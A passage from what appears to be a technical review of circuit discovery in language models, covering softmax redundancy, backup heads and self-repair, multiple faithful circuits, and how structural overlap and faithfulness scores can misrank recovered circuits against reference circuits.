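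Edin and colleagues give an example with three positions, which have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| first | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| first and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output unchanged, because the weight moves to a position with the same value. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

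Gradient-based methods miss both scores, just as they miss both parallel paths in the toy model. Raising the first score slightly increases the first weight and takes an equal amount from the second. As both positions hold the value 1, the gain and the loss cancel and the slope is exactly zero. The error then spreads backwards to every earlier component that helped to produce the scores. (Edin and colleagues build a corrected gradient on this observation, which belongs with the discovery methods.)

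This redundancy compensates only for changes to the attention scores. If a researcher replaced the value at the first position with 0 and left the attention weights alone, the output would fall to 0.5. Ablating the whole head would remove its entire output, leaving the softmax nothing to redistribute. The problem therefore arises mainly when researchers test the inputs that determine where a head attends, as they do in edge-level circuit discovery.

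To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for cases in which several positions contributed substantially to a head's output. They removed the two largest scores separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and results were similar in the other models they tested. They estimated these effects within the attention layer, without running the rest of the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a loss at the model's output is restored by softmax redundancy. Choosing cases with several contributing positions also makes redundancy look more common than it would in a random sample.

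Both positions in the example are active before anyone intervenes, so they are parallel paths, not backups. Edin and colleagues credit both, as one would hold two soldiers in a firing squad responsible if they shot at the same moment. By the same reasoning, a reference circuit should include the components that direct attention to each position, even if ablating them one at a time has no effect. A circuit that lists connections by token position can represent this redundancy, but one that lists only heads can't, because the head appears once however many of its positions are redundant.

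### Switching on or easing off

Erasing neurons and negative heads repair damage by doing less of what they were already doing, while a backup head appears to switch on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference is mostly a product of the experiment, because an ablation compares only two states and does not show what happens between them.

They describe a component's contribution to the score with a straight line,

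E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose from the previous section, 1 in the intact model and −1 when the upstream signal is fully reversed. The constant "own" is what the component contributes at the midpoint, and γ is its sensitivity to the signal. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

A head with own = 0.14 and γ = −0.07 contributes 0.07 in the intact model, 0.14 at the midpoint and 0.21 when the signal is fully reversed. It follows the same rule throughout, but a researcher who saw only the intact and fully reversed cases would report that its contribution had tripled and might call it a backup. A head that switched on would stay at 0.07 until the signal had fallen below some threshold.

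Ahmad and colleagues applied this to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. In the true-or-false task, they could also partly predict a component's sensitivity from the weights alone. The more closely a component's input weights aligned with the output of the neurons carrying the verdict, the larger the magnitude of γ tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 81 components. But the alignment predicted the component's effect in the intact model about equally well, so this correlation is not specific evidence about repair.

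The gradual takeover that Gong and colleagues saw when they removed the Name Movers one at a time fits this account. But Ahmad and colleagues overstate the case in claiming that self-repair has a single explanation. Three of the ten heads did not follow the line, and responses in the true-or-false task levelled off beyond the signal's natural range. The account also does not cover the final normalisation, which rescales everything, or softmax redundancy, where losing one position has no effect and the full effect appears only when a second is lost.

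If they are right about most backup heads, there is a stronger case for including these heads in reference circuits. A head that constantly adjusts to the Name Movers is connected to them in the intact model, however little it writes. A circuit drawn with edges could then include the connection from Name Mover to backup as a working part, even if the backup produces little of the answer.

### Why models repair themselves

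Language models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use, so their ability to cope with the loss needs explaining. Wang and colleagues suspected that this ability comes from dropout. A model that relied on one head to copy names would do badly whenever dropout interfered with that head, so training would favour backup heads.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without any dropout, and they regard the dropout hypothesis as disproved. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. Another relevant difference is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, while Pythia uses two separate ones. Isolating the effect of dropout would require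 training the same model with and without it.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may supply a "natural dropout". If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a model with backup components would lose less performance while the broken one recovers, even if the backups are useless afterwards. They mention superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, as another proposed cause.

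Another explanation is that self-repair is a by-product of how models normally reach an answer. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the *iterative inference hypothesis*, each layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction carried by the residual stream. Suppose an early component adds a signal that the sentence needs a name. The first head able to supply the name does so and marks the need as met. If that head is missing, the need is still unmet when the stream reaches the next capable head, which can then supply the name.

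Some of their experiments support this. Backup heads also copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so copying is something they normally do. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers read, the backup heads began to copy the name. They also fed individual heads' output back into those heads' input. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less the more of its own output it received, as one would expect if that output signaled that the task was already done.

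Other heads, however, contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not predict. Rushing and Nanda also concede that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to trigger repair, and that the IOI circuit contains specialised stages, such as S-Inhibition, that don't look like successive attempts at the same task. The hypothesis may hold only for the last steps of a computation, where many heads can write the answer.

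McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads may form to correct errors by restraining overconfidence or naive copying. In GPT-2 small, removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. Another idea is that these heads stop the model from repeating the current word, which is a risk when the model uses the same matrix to read and write tokens. This can't explain the negative heads in models that use separate matrices.

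Gupta and colleagues looked for such an excess by decoding the prediction after each layer of the Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, the lead was highest at the output. The smaller models may therefore need late suppression to correct an overshoot, and an ablation releases that suppression.

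Across training checkpoints of four models, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, which gives this idea some support. But Gupta and colleagues did not manipulate either one, so they can't say whether the overshoot causes the suppression. The size of the overshoot also depends on the method used to decode the intermediate layers.

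## When one task has several separate faithful circuits

Backup heads and erasing neurons respond to damage. A model could also have several complete routes to an answer that are all active on every run, like the two parallel paths in the toy model. A discovery method could then find any of several correct circuits, and one that barely resembles the reference circuit might explain the behaviour just as well.

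*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that real language models have several separate faithful circuits for one task. It disputes the *functional anisotropy hypothesis*, the paper's term for the assumption that each of a model's abilities comes from one circuit, or nearly one. Scoring a recovered circuit against a single reference circuit relies on that assumption.

### Searching for a second circuit

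The search builds on DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges of the model to keep. Each edge e gets an adjustable number l, and the function σ turns l into a probability of keeping the edge. During training, a random draw based on this probability switches each edge on or off. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers but leaves the model's own weights alone. It minimises a sum of four penalties:

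loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap.

The first penalty is high when the circuit gives wrong answers, the second when it keeps many edges, and the third when the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The researchers added the fourth. If R is the set of edges in circuits already found and |E| is the number of edges in the model, then

overlap = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R.

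Reusing an edge adds a penalty, but an edge that helps the task enough will still stay in the circuit.

To test a circuit, the researchers zero-ablate every edge outside it and count how often the correct name gets a higher probability than the other name. Guessing would give 50%. They use only prompts that GPT-2 small gets right. On the indirect object task they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
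|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges that belong to at least one of them, so their intersection-over-union is 4.1%. The researchers describe this as close to chance. If B's 1,289 edges were chosen at random from the model's 32,491, B would share on average 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491, or about 46, of A's 1,158 edges. The intersection-over-union would then be 46 / 2,401, or 1.9%.

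The actual overlap is 96 edges, about twice the average of 46 for random selections. Random selections would vary by only six or seven edges around that average, so chance does not explain the overlap, which occurred even though the search penalised sharing. Part of the excess may arise because a working circuit needs connected paths from input to output, which limits the edges it can use.

Without the overlap penalty, two runs that differ only in their random starting point find circuits that overlap by 18.5%, roughly twelve times the chance level for circuits of that size. So the search selects certain edges more often than chance, and it finds circuits as different as A and B when the penalty steers it away from those edges.

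How separate the circuits look also depends on whether one compares their nodes or their connections. Circuit A contains 67.7% of the model's nodes and circuit B contains 73.0%. Their node overlap is 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random selections of those sizes. They use many of the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently.

The researchers repeated the search on eight other tasks, seven about grammar and one about completing code documentation. For each task they found two circuits that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100%.

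### Twenty circuits and what they share

They then collected 20 circuits for the indirect object task, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 distinct edges, but only 11 of these (0.15%) appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core.

The low percentage is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the set of edges common to every circuit can only shrink as more circuits are added. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The real circuits cover about half as many, so the search repeatedly selects edges from the same part of the model.

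The 11 shared edges reach over 90% accuracy with everything else zeroed. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit raise this to nearly 100%, and many different sets of edges may provide this gain equally well. Two circuits can therefore have very low overlap even when they share the edges that account for most of the accuracy.

The researchers searched within the 11 edges and found a circuit of only three that reaches 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two Negative Name Movers.

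The wiring suggests an untested explanation of how such a circuit could work. The head's query and key inputs are zeroed, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. Its weights lower the logit of the tokens it attends to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the correct answer from a head that lowers the logit of that answer in the intact model.

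The three edges are hard to replace. Removing them from the circuits found earlier lowers average accuracy to 52.3%, about as good as guessing. When the search was not allowed to use them, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. Removing them from the whole model lowers its accuracy to 31.2%, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

The researchers still argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. They split the prompts by whether the first clause reads "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", and searched each group separately with all three edges banned. Both searches found sparse circuits that worked well, but each search covered only one name order, so its result can't replace a circuit that handles both.

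They also report that cutting any one of the three edges in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. This is strange for a chain, since one cut should already block it. Once the last edge is cut, head 10.7 can affect the answer only through the few components after it, yet also cutting its value input lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. The result needs an explanation before it can support a claim about redundancy.

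### Two working circuits are not yet two parallel paths

The researchers distinguish their circuits from backup heads by claiming that all the circuits are active in the intact model. But running a circuit alone can't show this, because the test can activate a component that is idle in the intact model, as it did with the toy circuit {b}.

The accuracies in the table also cast doubt on whether A and B are parallel paths. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in the model. If the paths were parallel, most of B should still work, but accuracy is 46.2%. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the remaining edges interfere with B once A is gone. Training also favoured this outcome, since the completeness penalty rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task.

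Alternatively, the search may build a circuit rather than find one. It can choose among 2^32,491 sets of edges, and it learns from the right answers. Zeroing the rest of the model changes the input to every remaining component, so a set of edges could solve the task in a way the intact model never does. The three-edge circuit may be an example. One could test for this by running the same search on a model with random weights, or by comparing activations inside each circuit with those in the intact model.

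The researchers' own results with Edge Pruning, another method that learns masks, show how much the training target matters:

| Training target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to the task | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| The model's full output distribution | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |

Circuits agree more when they must reproduce more of the model's behaviour. The broader target may keep edges unrelated to the task, as the researchers think, but it also rules out circuits that produce the right name while behaving unlike the model in other ways.

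ACDC's circuits also vary, because it has to choose arbitrarily between redundant edges, as it did with the toy backup pair. The researchers ran it repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With the gentler resample ablation, its circuits averaged 353 edges, about half of which (174) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

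The evidence from a second model, Pythia-160M, is weaker because its circuits are much less faithful than those in GPT-2 small. Twenty circuits for the indirect object task differed from one another, sharing 39 edges out of 11,470, but their average accuracy was only 79.6%.

### The counting argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also proves that low-overlap circuits can exist. The proof assumes that each edge has a fixed effect on the output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. All the possible sums lie within a limited range, which can be divided into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and therefore have similar effects.

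Circuits in the same cell produce nearly the same scores, so they give the same answer if the model's first choice leads by a wide enough margin. If a cell contains enough circuits, at least two of them must have few edges in common.

The proof leaves out the normalisation layers and assumes that the edges' effects add up. That is a strong assumption when a test removes 96% of the edges at once, and it excludes the backups, ceilings and softmax effects that produce much of the redundancy in real models. The proof also assumes, rather than derives, that the circuits are faithful, meaning that their scores stay close to the intact model's. Without this assumption, two circuits in the same cell would agree with each other but could both be wrong.

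The proof's guarantee also holds only for small sets of prompts. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156 such edges and fewer than 2^156 possible circuits. Even with only two cells per output score, 156 scores create 2^156 cells. Each prompt gives two scores, one for each name, so 78 prompts are enough to end the guarantee. Scores on similar prompts move together, so they may occupy fewer cells in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that this happens in GPT-2.

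Very small networks can be checked more directly because researchers can examine every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this with small MLPs trained on Boolean functions such as "and" and "or". According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, Méloux's team found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network causally. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size. This is good evidence that standard criteria don't always single out one explanation, but we can't infer from it how many a trained language model has.

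### Different edges, similar computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues agree that a single model can yield many faithful circuits, but they think these often represent one mechanism. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence like "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, and the model has to produce "D". They ran ACDC separately on four sets of words, grouped by how common the words are in the training text, and on a mixed set. Three runs for each model and set gave 75 circuits.

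ACDC found different circuits for different frequency groups, which might suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found for all five word sets, added those found for only one set, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the word set they came from.

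| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between runs on the same frequency group | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Overlap between runs on different groups | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all five sets | 67% | 14% |
| Gain from one set's own edges, tested on that set | 30 points | 76 points |
| Gain from the same edges, tested on the other sets | 28 points | 73 points |

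The extra edges helped almost equally on every set. Alone, they had 0% accuracy, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit. This shared part also included most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying.

A strict core, which keeps only the edges found in every run, can look inadequate because ACDC selects different supporting edges on different runs, and the core omits some useful ones. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same frequency group, yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on its own.

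But the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In the same model, circuits found on the two rarer groups scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on the two more common groups scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their tests did detect specialisation in six small transformers trained to follow different rules under different cues. However, the tests on Pythia would miss a difference between token positions or between features inside one component.

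Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. So here, too, the existence of other faithful circuits doesn't mean the model has an independent spare.

### Sampling noise and prompt wording

Some differences between circuits may come from errors in estimating which edges matter. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and ran circuit discovery on each. The samples came from the same distribution, so a stable method would have returned nearly the same circuit each time. Their baseline, EAP-IG, averages gradients as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and its circuits changed from sample to sample.

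Wu and colleagues trace part of this instability to how EAP-IG averages slopes. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the output's slope is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second. The output rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, but EAP-IG weights the two slopes equally and estimates 1 × (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the activation moved and gets 1.4. CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better, with similar faithfulness.

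Better estimates can reduce the number of apparent alternatives without any change in the model. Noise explains why two runs select different edges, but both circuits can work only if some of those edges are replaceable or contribute very little.

Changing a prompt's wording can change the recovered circuit. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped considerably, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The model may have only one route for each kind of sentence, so this isn't redundancy. But a single reference circuit for the whole task may average over several mechanisms. The same may be true of the indirect object task, where the two names can appear in either order.

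When two circuits are compared prompt by prompt, a large difference in their unfaithfulness scores need not mean that they behave very differently. Wu and colleagues found very high scores on some prompts, mostly where the model barely preferred the right answer. If the intact model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.20, but unfaithfulness is |1 − 0.21/0.01| = 20.

### Removing the first circuit and searching again

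A direct way to look for a separate circuit is to delete the first one and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a task about living and non-living things. A sentence that begins "The victim was examined by the" needs a person next, while "The victim was blinded by the" suits an object or event. The researchers compared the logits a model gave to hundreds of nouns for people with those it gave to hundreds of inanimate nouns.

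In each of four models, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then removed all its edges and ran the search on what remained. In a second test they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The table gives the best faithfulness that any new circuit reached:

| Model | First circuit | After removing the whole circuit | After removing the top 20 |
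|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

Ablating the top 20 lowered the model's faithfulness to 0.06 or less, while ablating the most damaging other group of the same size left it at 0.58. The first circuits were also stable, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between runs on different samples of prompts. These results show little sign, on this task, of the variety that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found.

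Punzo and colleagues caution that they haven't ruled out distributed redundancy. A replacement circuit might need a different training target, different prompts or a much larger set of edges. The connection from the input to the first MLP also ranks among the most important in their circuits. If nearly every route passes through it, deleting it would disable those routes, and the second search would fail even if many routes branch off later.

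The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Punzo and colleagues banned every edge of the first circuit, while the search that produced A and B only discouraged reuse and still reused 96 edges. When the second group did ban edges, banning three was enough to stop the search from finding a good circuit for the full indirect object task. Both results fit a model with a few connections that are hard to replace and many ways to complete the rest of the circuit.

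### What a low structural score means here

Suppose the answer key is circuit A and a discovery method returns circuit B. Both circuits answer every prompt correctly, but B's precision is 96 / 1,289, or 7.4%, and its recall is 96 / 1,158, or 8.3%. These low scores show that the method didn't recover A, but they don't show that B is wrong. B's accuracy also doesn't show that the intact model uses B.

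Knowing how much a method's results vary between runs helps in interpreting its score against a reference circuit. Two equally large circuits with an overlap of 18.5% share about 31% of their edges. If repeated runs overlap only that much, a precision of 31% against the reference may reflect the method's normal variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Missing one of those edges is a more serious fault than missing one that appears less consistently.

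A low structural score is stronger evidence against a method when the model is purpose-built, like those in InterpBench. Their training penalises redundant routes, so if the method returns a very different circuit, redundancy is less likely to be the reason.

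## When a circuit matches the reference and still fails

A circuit can also contain nearly everything in the reference and still fail to do the task. Hanna and colleagues showed this in 2024, when many researchers graded discovery methods by overlap with hand-made circuits. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), the older of the two gradient methods they compared, and for each of two tasks took the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the published circuit's components. On the indirect object task, the circuit's faithfulness was 0%, no better than the model's performance on corrupted prompts. On Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41, it was 51%.

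Results on a third task, subject–verb agreement, suggest how this can happen. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should favour "are" over "is". Hanna and colleagues patched every edge one at a time and built a circuit from the results, then compared the gradient methods' circuits with it. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than the newer EAP-IG's circuit did. Yet EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness, while the other two did well. The likely cause is that EAP's circuit lacks a single edge, the one that carries the input to the first MLP, much like the earlier example of a chain with one missing step.

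EAP missed that single edge because the gradient it relies on can be close to zero even for an essential edge. Redundancy doesn't explain the failure. Patching only that edge in the intact model gave it a high score, so no backup path was making up for its loss.

The IOI failure may have a similar cause, though Hanna and colleagues don't identify one. The published IOI circuit lists only attention heads, so a recovered circuit can include all of them but lack MLP connections they depend on.

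### Overlap between tasks and between prompts

Hanna and colleagues also asked whether overlap shows that a model solves two tasks in the same way. They found a circuit for each of nine tasks and ran it on the other eight. Across all pairs, node overlap correlated with faithfulness on the other task at 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks.

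Moderate overlap is much less informative. The circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other") had a node intersection-over-union of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Intersection-over-union is the same in both directions, so it can't predict two different results. Hanna and colleagues instead tried recall, which depends on direction. It reflected the wide coverage of the large category circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including Greater-Than and the category task.

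The same asymmetry appears within a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested 136 pairs of circuits on each other's prompts:

| Result of swapping the prompts | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
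| both circuits still work | 43 | 0.54 |
| only one still works | 86 | 0.55 |
| neither works | 7 | 0.45 |

Edge overlap barely distinguishes the first two rows. In one case, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

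A recovered circuit can therefore match a reference closely and still fail because the test prompts differ from the prompts used to derive the reference. Again, this can happen without redundancy.

Mixing the prompts can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mixture of arithmetic and the box task, and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Most of the mixed circuit's edges were also in one or both of the circuits found on the separate tasks, so it seems to have combined two mechanisms.

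### One circuit, several tests

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers test the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. This test keeps every outgoing connection of a retained head, including those the description leaves out.

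The details of mean ablation also affect the score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the average, and that they needed only about four prompts to reproduce the published 87%. They hypothesize that an average over a few prompts still favors particular names and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average removes the information cleanly. The score also depends on the order of the names. When Mary is the right answer, prompts that begin "When John and Mary" score consistently higher than those that begin "When Mary and John".

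Whether a test destroys or restores signals determines which gaps in a circuit it can find. Miller and colleagues point out that when researchers run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components, the restored signals can also flow through connections outside the circuit. A circuit with a missing link might therefore pass the test.

### References that don't work as written

The published Docstring circuit passed a restoration test of this kind. It comes from a four-layer model without MLPs that completes the documentation of Python functions. Geng and colleagues tested the circuit's 24 edges more strictly by replacing the activations on all the model's other edges with activations from other prompts. The circuit then gave the same answer as the intact model only 34% of the time.

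They also asked four discovery methods for circuits of exactly 24 edges. Three of the methods beat the reference on average:

| Source of the circuit | Average agreement with the intact model |
|---|---|
| Published reference | 34.0% |
| EAP | 27.9% |
| EAP-IG | 34.5% |
| ACDC | 36.0% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 37.2% |

These methods would get a lower structural score for departing from a circuit that works slightly worse than theirs. However, the low figures don't show that the human analysis was wrong about what the heads do. No method averaged above 38%, so 24 edges may be too few for this test.

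Geng and colleagues found that the edges listed in InterpBench don't always describe a circuit that runs as designed, even though its creators built the circuits into the models, which should prevent such problems. InterpBench's own test keeps whole components. Keeping only the listed edges can lose some of what those components contribute. To reproduce the benchmark's behaviour exactly, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of every retained component. This increased the number of edges from 30 to 587 for one task, and from 9–20 to 72–177 for the other nine.

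The benchmark's training procedure probably explains this. It swaps the outputs of whole components, which controls which components matter but does not stop the model from sending their signals along unlisted connections. Some of the 587 edges may carry nothing useful, since Geng and colleagues did not search for the smallest set that works.

A method that returned exactly the 587 working edges would have a precision of only 5% (30/587) against the published list, while one that returned just the 30 listed edges would have perfect precision and recall, even though its circuit might not run properly. Geng and colleagues left out InterpBench's simplified IOI circuit because they had not worked out how to convert it.

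### Inputs from outside the circuit

The parts of a circuit may need signals from components that do none of the task. Suppose component p adds 2.5 to the logit difference, but only while it receives a signal from component s that is the same on every prompt. Component r adds 0.5 regardless of the other two, so the intact model gives 3.0. A researcher looked for components that carry information about the names and published {p, r} as the reference. Averaged over prompts, p and r favour neither name, so mean ablation removes their contributions but keeps the constant signal from s. Zero ablation removes that signal as well.

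| Circuit | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| {r} | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| {p, r} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| {p, r, s} | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under zero ablation, a circuit that matches the reference perfectly has a faithfulness of 0.17. The order of the two single-component circuits also reverses, putting {r} above {p}, even though p supplies five sixths of the model's answer. The model has no redundancy, because nothing can replace any of its three components.

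Resample ablation would also preserve the constant, but some supporting signals vary between prompts. If s marked the position of a name, replacing s with its value from a prompt where the name appears elsewhere would direct p to the wrong position. Geng and colleagues call this effect *context distortion*, in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the conditions under which the circuit operates.

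*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a report from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives examples from small transformers whose weights are mostly zero. In one model, a head attends from the last word to a person's name to choose "he" or "she". In the extracted circuit, that head spreads its attention evenly, and the circuit still predicts the correct pronoun. In another circuit, a node that originally responded positively to male names responds negatively to female ones. A structural score would count both the head and the node as correctly recovered, although they behave differently once the rest of the model is removed.

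The same report supports the earlier suspicion that a search can build a circuit the model does not use. It describes an invented task in which "is" must follow a male name and "when" must follow a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

The nodes whose removal did the most damage were often missing from the extracted circuits. The author suspects that many of them only keep activations in their normal range, much as s does. If so, they pose a problem for reference circuits, because the model fails without them even though they carry no information about the answer.

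### Edited reference circuits

To measure how often such effects make a worse circuit look better, Geng and colleagues started from the reference circuits for 14 tasks, four from published analyses and ten from InterpBench. They removed some edges from each reference at random and added the same number from outside it, so its size stayed the same. For the acronym task, they swapped heads instead. The edits ranged from a single edge to 75% of the reference, usually with 30 circuits at each level.

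They judged a circuit by Q, the share of answers on which it agrees with the intact model. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid later years. They measured Q on 100 held-out prompts, always using resample ablation with replacements from three other prompts.

Because each swap removes a reference edge and adds an outside one, precision and recall fall together, and Q shows what the lost overlap costs:

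| Share of the reference replaced | none | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 94.7% | 87.0% | 66.2% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| InterpBench task 97 | 100% | 74.7% | 54.4% | 29.1% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| InterpBench task 111 | 97.3% | 95.1% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

On task 97, a circuit with 95% precision and recall loses a quarter of its agreement with the model on average. On task 111, a circuit with 25% precision and recall still agrees with the model 90% of the time. So structural scores can be a poor guide to agreement, even on models with built-in circuits. High agreement at low overlap could come from redundant paths, but task 111 might also have one very common answer that almost any circuit gives.

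### Misranking

The faithfulness score under test, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the circuit, so higher is better. Geng and colleagues computed it on a separate set of 100 prompts. They call a pair of equally large circuits *misranked* if the better circuit B and the worse circuit W satisfy

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

No discovery algorithm takes part in this comparison. Both circuits are available, and the score picks out the wrong one. For most tasks there were 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs. The share of misranked pairs depended heavily on the ablation used to compute F:

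| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Under zero ablation on Greater-Than, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse than chance. The errors are also large, with the chosen circuit's Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

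A damaged circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the reference itself. The reference for InterpBench task 93 has 111 edges and a Q of 99.9%. In 30 circuits with 83 of those edges replaced, the average Q fell to 10.8%, yet all 30 had higher faithfulness scores than the reference under zero ablation. A researcher who relied on that score would reject a perfect structural match in favour of a circuit with a quarter of the right edges.

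These comparisons are slightly unfair to mean and zero ablation because Q always uses resample ablation, and F naturally agrees with Q more when both use the same method. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore measures how strongly two ablation methods disagree. It is evidence against zero ablation only if one accepts resample ablation as the better standard. This objection doesn't apply to the resample column, which still contains errors.

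Changing the formula for the score doesn't eliminate misrankings. Over all 14 tasks under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 3.7% of pairs, logit difference 6.1% and probability difference 5.2%. Which formula does best depends on the task. Under zero ablation on IOI, logit difference misranked 79% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for KL divergence. On Greater-Than, logit difference misranked 25%, compared with 53.4% for KL divergence.

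### Circuits from discovery methods

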